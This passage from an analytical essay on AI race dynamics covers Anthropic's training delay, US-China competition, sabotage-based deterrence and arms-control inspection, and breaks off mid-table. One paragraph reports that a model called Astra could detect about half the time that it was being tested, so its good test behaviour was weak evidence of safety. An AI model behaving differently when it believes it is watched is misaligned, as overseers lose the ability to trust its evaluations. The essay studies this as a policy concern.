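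Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay puts a company further behind when the whole field is advancing faster. If two equal companies both double their capabilities every year and one loses six weeks, it falls about 8% behind. If capabilities double every four months, the same six weeks leave it 21% behind.

The delay slows overall progress much less. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Associated Press, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, carried by WPXI). A company working at double speed could stop completely for six weeks, which Anthropic isn't doing, and still make 77% more progress that year than in the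 previous one.

Better security for the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable trade secret, so part of the delay serves its commercial interests. The alignment work is less obviously good for sales. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI published a proposal for industry-wide limits a few hours after Amodei's announcement, but that proposal isn't itself a delay by OpenAI. It's too early to say whether any rival will delay too.

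### What the stock market did

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record, $75 billion, in June. Anthropic's shares closed 17% higher on the first day, at $97.17, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

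Before the listing, there was reason to expect investors to discourage caution. AI shares fell in September when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Martin argued in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the prospect of listing at valuations above a trillion dollars gave Anthropic and OpenAI a strong incentive to keep going, even if they sincerely wanted to slow down.

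However, Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the November announcement. The Associated Press gives a closing price of $106.45, up 15.9%. (The Bulgarian report, citing CNBC, gives a rise of 5%, possibly from earlier in the day.) The rise doesn't mean that investors liked the delay, because the same essay also contained good news about Claude. Amodei wrote that it was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell. Investors may have given this news more weight than the delay to the training run, or they may have thought six weeks too short to matter.

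The effect of Anthropic's listing on safety is unknown. The money could help the company afford delays, but shareholders could make those delays harder to justify. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI might behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it.

### Can a company slow down alone?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people can understand or control. Society might then need time to respond, but each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

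Many of the signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, help set the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, according to Fortune, and some people in the industry later credited it with the summer pauses. OpenAI links its own pause to the Hugging Face attack, which is a simpler explanation.

The statement describes pressure not to slow down alone, and some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Taken literally, this was contradicted by pauses over the next few months. The pauses of known length lasted two weeks, several weeks and, as currently planned, six weeks. All are shorter than the few months that Amodei says usually separate American companies, which is roughly what the basic model would predict. OpenAI's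 decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the model less well, because the company gave up a product that was almost ready.

Martin says the companies seem to see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which no company will slow down without some assurance that its rivals won't take advantage. This sounds more like an assurance game, so reliable information about each other could change the companies' behaviour if they mean what they say. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it helped to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and he wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it before the government got involved.

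Rodriguez thinks that automated research will make it much harder for one company to stop while its competitors continue. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. If a competitor had thousands of automated researchers working around the clock, it might do several months' worth of research during that pause, and the gap would keep growing.

Suppose two equally capable AI companies are each doubling their capabilities every four months, and one pauses for a month. It will then reach each level a month after the other and remain about 16% behind, though the absolute gap will grow as both companies improve. The delay would lengthen only if being ahead made the leader faster at every stage, for instance by attracting customers and investors who pay for more computing power. That is quite plausible in this industry, and it would make even a short pause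 risky.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and says that Anthropic has tried to create a "race to the top" by making safety something on which companies compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and that its responsible practices attract talented people. When candidates accept a job because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

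Some of the timing supports him. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included the promise to pause that it later abandoned. OpenAI published a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before a summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its policy days before a second summit in Seoul. The rivals may have been responding to governments as much as to Anthropic.

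In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says the companies haven't fully delivered this access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Competition seems to have both helped the promise spread and limited what it achieved, since rivals could use the companies' trade secrets.

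The recruitment mechanism also works best for practices that job candidates can see from outside the company. A candidate can find out whether a company publishes its safety research, but not whether it repeated a test that gave a worrying result. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may cite a practice just to show that they'd fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance.

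His main objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He thinks the "top" it has reached is still far too low, and that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the strategy also works for companies that aren't leading, though less powerfully, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

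The basic race model can show when a new entrant would raise or lower the risk of disaster. With an enmity of 1, public information and *μ* (the possible spread in capability) at 1.5, the risk is 52% with two teams and 63% with three. If the third team publishes techniques that halve the speed every team loses by being careful, the risk falls to 40%, lower than if that team had never entered. With these numbers, its techniques have to reduce that loss by about 28% to make up for the extra competition.

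Anthropic's defenders can name practices that other companies adopted from it, but nobody has measured how much those practices reduced risk. Critics argue that Anthropic has made OpenAI and Google move faster, but nobody has measured that effect either. DeepSeek's effect on OpenAI's schedule suggests that a strong new competitor speeds up others, whatever its intentions.

### Who gains from a slowdown?

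Some people doubt that the companies want to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, but gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he didn't consider the proposal genuine and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, probably wanted to continue at full speed. An analysis from Fudan University treats the proposal as part of a broader strategy that also includes defence work, cybersecurity and public policy.

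A coordinated slowdown could suit the leading companies. If everyone slows by the same amount, the company in front stays in front and has longer to profit from its current models. Warnings about dangerous models also advertise how powerful those models are. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But a sincerely worried company would want the same terms, because it would expect its rivals to reject a plan that made them lose their position.

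A company's decision to slow down alone is better evidence of its motives than a proposal that would bind everyone, because a leader that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to delay its own training run. A six-week delay could still be an easy way to gain the trust of regulators and recruits, particularly if the company's share price rises, but that explanation becomes less plausible as delays get longer. A selfish motive wouldn't make a slowdown a bad idea, though it would be a reason not to let the leading companies write the rules.

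### What might have happened without rivals

A fall in testing time from months to days isn't by itself evidence of a race, because even a monopoly would want to release models quickly. It would still have expensive data centres to pay for and investors waiting for a return. Long tests cost money, and customers would rather have a better model now than in six months.

Companies may also sincerely disagree with outsiders about the danger. Rodriguez reports that Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Rodriguez attributes this sort of decision to competition, but the executives may have found the evidence more reassuring than the testers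 did. Competition could also have made them easier to reassure without their noticing.

These explanations imply different timing. If rivals are responsible, companies should change release dates in response to competitors and restore precautions when their lead grows. Ordinary commercial pressure should produce the same haste whatever competitors do. The launch of GPT-4o and Altman's response to DeepSeek fit the first pattern. There is no equally clear public evidence for testing, which might be an internal message cancelling a particular test because a rival was about to launch. Investigators found that kind of record at Uber only after someone had died.

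### How experts rank competition

Researchers have also asked specialists how dangerous they think this competition is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These are some of the results:

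| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical precautions | Share naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not in the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

Competition ties with the top risk for severity but ranks lower for the chance of a catastrophe, although the margins of error are wide, at roughly 12% to 22% for competition. The severity ranking may differ from the top concerns partly because different people answered. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, while everyone chose three concerns from the whole list. People who study competition may see dangers that others miss, or they may have chosen the subject because it already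 worried them.

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated that practical precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, one of the largest reductions in the survey. This may mean the experts think races are relatively easy to moderate, or it may reflect a high initial estimate, which left more room for a reduction. Saeri and colleagues also left the precautions vague, so different experts may have imagined very different policies.

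The estimates are opinions about the future, not measurements. They also overlap. A rushed release that helped someone attack a power grid, for example, could fall under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks.

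## Competition between the United States and China over AI

Americans who oppose slowing AI down usually give China as the reason. They argue that if American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, an authoritarian government could end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. Some also want the United States to race to build very advanced AI first.

### The case for racing

The three main premises of the case for racing are that whoever first builds very advanced AI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, that China won't stop whatever the United States does, and that a country that is well ahead can use some of its lead to make its AI safe.

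Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, combined these ideas in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He wrote that in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He argued that a United States with a healthy lead could give up part of it to do extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

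In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Trump administration called winning "imperative" in its 2025 AI plan, whose title includes "Winning the Race". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts" (quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*).

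Sacks's reason for hurrying conflicts with Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a lead, because if every month counts, none can be spared for safety. Wanting a lead doesn't require rejecting precautions, though. Anthropic wants democracies to have a "commanding lead" by 2028, through tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models, partly to avoid a destabilising contest between equals. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, since it competes with the companies that copy the models.

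Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They then argue that two of these numbers are too high. Racing together is worth only 1, because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser:

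| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this table, racing is no longer always better for A, but it is never worse. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A does better by racing too. The argument for restraint therefore depends on A's choice affecting B's. Suppose B would hold back with a probability of 80% if A did, and 30% if A raced. Then A expects 2.4 from holding back and 1.6 from racing. If the probabilities are 60% and 50%, A expects 1.8 from holding back and 2.0 from racing.

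Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American decision to race would strongly influence China, because it would persuade China that it had to race too. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. But they note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, in which case even a country facing such a rival could do better by holding back.

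### Would winning be decisive?

An AI that could defeat all of today's systems might not defeat a rival system that was only slightly weaker. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect a decisive advantage to require a large lead, which would be hard to keep. They say AI companies have reached only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced governments. A rival that stole a model could quickly erase most of the lead. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, also think AI is rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly.

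Supporters of racing can argue that automated AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. This is the best argument that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but it makes it harder to believe that the winner could control its AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it.

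### What the winner could lose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country that races: it could lose the race it started, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI.

A race could lead to war because a state that expects a rival to gain complete dominance has a reason to attack before that happens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing country could avoid this risk in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what the technology could do, but then they wouldn't be racing either. It might hide the project, but the enormous data centres it needs are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race is close and victory is uncertain. Anthropic thinks a close contest would be dangerous and wants a "commanding lead", but by this reasoning such a lead would itself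 be dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A government would need very good evidence to risk nuclear war over computers. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would give both sides another reason to fight over the island.

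Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control AI. Safety researchers probably do need more powerful models to study, as supporters of racing often say, but if racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and finding a danger does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

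The winner of the race could harm its own country even if it kept control of its AI. A US government with an AI powerful enough to dominate China could also use it against American courts, voters and political opponents. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make this more likely because it rewards secrecy. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues reply that this dictatorship might arise in the United States.

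These objections apply mainly to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to preserve a general technological advantage over China without such a race. Someone who thinks AI will be very useful but won't enable anyone to dominate the world can support competing for that advantage and still reject the race for superintelligence.

### How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

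AI could make a nuclear power less sure that it could retaliate after an attack, by helping its rival find submarines and mobile missile launchers, improve missile defences or break into the systems that carry launch orders. It could also leave less time for decisions. A state that feared losing its weapons might let software decide when to fire them. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with its "dead hand", a system for launching missiles if a first strike had killed the leadership.

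The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures available to a nuclear state. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has ten hidden launchers, and AI gives an attacker a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one launcher survives. If the attacker's chance rises to 99% for each launcher, there is still a 10% chance that at least one survives, and one missile could destroy a city. But the chances might not be independent, because a single breakthrough in detection could expose every submarine at once, much as one accident defeated several safeguards at Goldsboro.

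Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, a government may wrongly believe that its deterrent is about to fail, because nobody can count an AI system's abilities the way they can count missile silos in satellite images. Rendall and colleagues worry that this fear could make states quick to launch in a crisis, even if no first strike would have worked. AI could also make nuclear weapons easier to protect, for instance by helping to hide them or to secure their communications. We don't yet know whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, so it's too early to say that it will undermine deterrence.

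### Threatening to sabotage the rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang oppose a race and propose a form of deterrence that doesn't rely on trust. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that might give a rival dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The threats range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to bombing data centres as a last resort. If every power believed the threats, none would gain by starting such a project.

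Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the proposal could buy time but doubt it would be stable. Both sides would have to agree roughly on which projects were intolerable, and the threshold would change as the technology improved. More efficient algorithms would eventually let developers use smaller computers that are harder to find. If projects also became well protected against hackers and spies, missiles would be the only remaining way to attack them.

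Another weakness of MAIM is that a state would have to act before any attack, based on an estimate of what a rival was doing inside a building. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this problem because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is hard to miss. The missile gap shows how wrong estimates of a rival's capabilities can be, and under MAIM such a mistake could start a war instead of an arms build-up.

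### Is China racing?

Chinese AI companies are competing with American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted in June 2026 that China would match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with alarming hacking abilities, before the end of the year. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, reached first place on a popular coding leaderboard within hours of its release. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that AGI was a good bet.

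The Chinese government's strategy looks different. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes a policy of making China self-sufficient in chips, lowering costs and using AI in the physical economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls this "fast follow": China accepts worse models for about ten years while it catches up in making chips and tries to lead in applying AI. In 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in favor of open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai, though ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* questions whether that commitment will last. If the government wanted AI for military dominance, it would have little reason to let Chinese companies give away their best models.

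Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. Some of that evidence has weakened since. The United States has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, and American developers now try hard to stop those companies from copying their models. But the US government has also allowed some sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that even the United States doesn't always act as if it were racing.

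The United States and China don't seem to be in a symmetrical race to superintelligence, but to some extent they still react to each other in the way that defines an arms race. American officials hurry because they fear China, and American chip controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Public evidence can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, but an AI project on that scale would need chips that China is short of.

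Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, objects to the race picture for a different reason. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, published in Time in 2023, she argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared this to people standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may drown everybody, so each person's best choice may be to walk slowly, even if others don't. Her argument works if one more runner adds a lot to the danger, but it is weaker if the ice will break anyway once somebody else runs, which supporters of racing think is the case.

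### Who promotes the race story

The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance, and concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In later work with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, he examined the technology industry's part in the US-China "AI race". Rendall and colleagues, who draw on both papers, say much of the lobbying comes from that industry, and that some promoters probably believe the story while others may be exaggerating.

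The claim that the United States and China are racing to develop AI is useful to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI used competition with China to argue against certain regulations, including rules on training AI with copyrighted material. The claim may still be true, because a company can have a selfish reason to give a true warning, just as the US Air Force had a selfish reason to warn about Soviet missiles that might have existed. But the companies' interest is a reason to seek evidence from people who don't benefit from the claim.

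Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, say that talk of an AI race is already lowering safety standards for military AI. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. During the Cold War, Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people, and he thought that elected governments, advised by experts, should decide what risk was acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now largely set such limits themselves, and they warn that unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure could leave the United States weaker against China.

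The comparison makes Cold War safety practices look slightly better than they were. Starr's limit applied to power stations, while the armed forces were flying hydrogen bombs over North Carolina and resisting coded locks on nuclear weapons. But the comparison shows that a country can set strict limits for a civilian technology during an arms race.

### How far behind is China?

Several groups have tried to measure the American lead. Epoch AI, a research group, dates models by their public release. The UK's AI Security Institute compared the best closed models with leading Chinese models that anyone can download, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Stanford's AI Index compared the scores of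 each country's top model, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

| Source of the estimate | China's lag | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 7 months on average | None given |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Shrinking, from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
| CAISI | About 8 months | Growing |
| Stanford | A 2.7% difference in scores in March 2026 | "Effectively closed" |

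Stanford's result is closer to the others than it seems. If the best score rises by 5% a year, a model that is 2.7% behind is still more than six months behind. The measured gap also depends on the tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to the newest American models, but in CAISI's private tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, and The Decoder notes that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

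In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The shorter estimate comes mostly from Epoch. The newsletter suggests that the true lag is about two months longer than Epoch's figure, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

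The longer estimate starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk adds a little for other ways of catching up, such as theft, hearing about new techniques, and buying training data once it is cheap.

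The evidence on distillation is thin. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. That shows how much a weak model can learn from a strong one, but not how much distillation helps a model that is already nearly as good. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Stanford researcher Graham Webster says there is also "real innovation going on" at Chinese companies, and that China leads for users who need a capable model they can run on their own computers without anyone's permission.

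### What would happen if the United States slowed down

Whether the United States can risk slowing down depends on how its lead over China would change, not on the lead's current size, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. If Chinese companies depend on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that Chinese companies, working alone, would be 13 months behind and would progress as fast as American ones, and that copying released American models always closes half the distance. Leave aside the models that American companies already keep to themselves. The lags would then be:

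| | Lag behind the best American model | Lag behind the best released American model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| American companies stop work for six months | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |
| They keep working but release models six months later | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Copying ends | 13 months | 13 months |
| Copying ends and American companies stop for six months | 7 months | 7 months |

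In this example, a complete six-month stop shortens the United States' lead by three months instead of six. A release delay makes the true lead larger, because Chinese companies have older models to copy. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restrictions would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, while release delays would probably preserve it. ChinaTalk argues that this strengthens the case for American regulation even without a deal with China. But a release delay only gives people more time to test a model before the public can use it, and does not stop an AI from escaping control inside the company that built it.

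A limit that halved American companies' computing power would also reduce the lead they get from it by only about a quarter, if each doubling of computing power adds equally to that lead. Their 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each would be worth about three and a quarter months.

The calculation could be wrong if Chinese models became good enough to speed up Chinese research, because China's progress would then depend less on American releases. China seems to be closest to the United States in coding, which is the skill an AI needs most to help build its successor. Coding is also where Chinese companies appear to have copied American models most, since a model's actions stay visible there even when its maker hides its reasoning.

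Copying may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that these defences and the new limits on renting chips could increase the lag to nine months. If these measures worked, the American lead would be longer, but an American pause would use it up twice as fast because Chinese companies would no longer slow down too (see the last row of the table).

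Some Chinese companies want to stop copying. Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, he did this partly to avoid angering the White House. He also reportedly said that distillation could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but not put it ahead.

Over a longer period, chips matter more than distillation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the United States to keep its advantage in computing power through 2027, even if it enforces its export controls badly. A slowdown in AI development of a few months wouldn't change that advantage, but one lasting ten years would give China time to build the chip industry it is planning.

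### How well the race models fit

In the basic race model, the side in the lead takes less care when its rival is close behind and hates losing. American politicians often talk as if they would strongly mind a Chinese victory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare their attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. How much Chinese leaders would mind an American victory is harder to tell from outside.

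The gap may be less dangerous than it looks, because copying that closes only part of the distance, as in the example above, never puts the copier in front. In that case, the gap that matters in the basic model would be 13 months rather than 6.5, so the leader could take twice as much care without giving its rival a reason to overtake. But even a follower with no chance of winning can cause a disaster with its own model.

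An American AI company's closest competitor is usually another American company, so much of the pressure that people blame on China would remain even if China stopped competing. Rules that slowed all the American companies together could relieve that remaining pressure.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a laggard will gamble on a dangerous technology if it hates losing and has a reasonable chance of winning outright. Chinese companies have a sixteenth of the computing power, so they probably don't have that chance, and their "fast follow" strategy looks more like waiting than gambling. If China caught up in chips while the two countries remained hostile, a gamble would become more tempting.

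People disagree most about how much a small lead matters. If Ding and Dafoe are right that military benefits spread slowly, a six-month lead shouldn't be decisive, and there is little reason to cut safety to gain one. Such a lead could be decisive, however, if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. The warning about hype from Emery-Xu and colleagues implies that an official who keeps saying every month counts can make a race more dangerous even if he is wrong.

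## How races are slowed or stopped

A government that believes every month counts is unlikely to slow down just because its rival promises to. It will want to inspect the rival's laboratories, and the rival may have good reasons to refuse. Other remedies penalize carelessness, build trust between competitors or reduce the number of competitors, but most still depend on someone being able to detect cheating.

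### The inspector as spy

Rival states could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they rarely do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this mainly to the problem of inspection. Inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise may also reveal where its weapons are and how to destroy them. Less thorough inspections are safer for that state but reveal too little to satisfy the other side.

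Suppose a treaty would leave each side 10 points better off than no treaty. A state that cheats gains 20 points if nobody notices and 0 if inspectors catch it, so it will comply only if they catch at least half of all violations. If inspections that thorough also reveal secrets worth 12 points, the host ends up 2 points worse off than without the treaty, and it refuses. If inspectors could catch as many violations while learning only 4 points' worth of secrets, each side would gain 6 points.

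Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. It feared that full openness would help the United States attack it. That fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Saddam also obstructed the inspectors because he wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

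Disagreement over inspections shaped the first treaty on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check that suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union weren't underground explosions. The Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three. That summer the two countries agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's tests from a distance, but not underground. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, but both countries went on testing new weapons underground.

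### Three treaties, one with inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains that some powerful countries thought biological weapons less effective than others they had, so checking compliance mattered less to them. The Soviet Union then broke the convention on a huge scale. Trager still thinks the treaty probably did a lot of good, because Syria is the only state that has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and scientists can't admit to working on them. He concedes that nobody can know what states would have built without it. But a state that has to hide a weapon can't easily use it to threaten anyone, so it has one less reason to have the weapon.

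Governments later spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose its biological defences and its companies' secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem as a tradeoff in which inspections must reveal enough to detect cheating without endangering the inspected country's security. In *The Precipice*, Ord notes that the convention had four permanent staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

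The Environmental Modification Convention of 1976 bans hostile changes to the weather and other natural processes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean a season or so. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. No state has yet formally accused another of breaking the convention. The treaty may have kept other programmes from starting, but it did not end the United States' rainmaking over Vietnam, which had already stopped in 1972.

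The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which both countries valued. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also posted inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants.

Inspectors still had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the two looked identical from outside but carried different warheads. Experts developed equipment that distinguished the missiles by measuring their neutron emissions, with little disruption to the base. Like the less intrusive inspection in the example above, this method checked compliance while revealing little else.

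Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. The timing fits the idea that inspections had kept both sides in compliance. But the treaty came as the Cold War was ending and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending, so the inspections may have been as much a result of improving relations as a cause.

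These cases suggest that a treaty without inspectors can work if states don't much want the weapon. Few governments are that indifferent to AI. Trager describes how governments spent eight years discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, and then barely agreed to ten more days of talks.

### When regulation helps

Within a country, a legislature can change the payoff from cutting corners without sending inspectors across a border. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts ask when it should. In their model, careless teams work faster than careful ones, but a careless winner loses everything with probability *r*. Say that carelessness makes a team 50% faster and that the prize is worth 100, with teams that finish together sharing it. If we count winnings per unit of time and ignore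 smaller earnings along the way, a team gets:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
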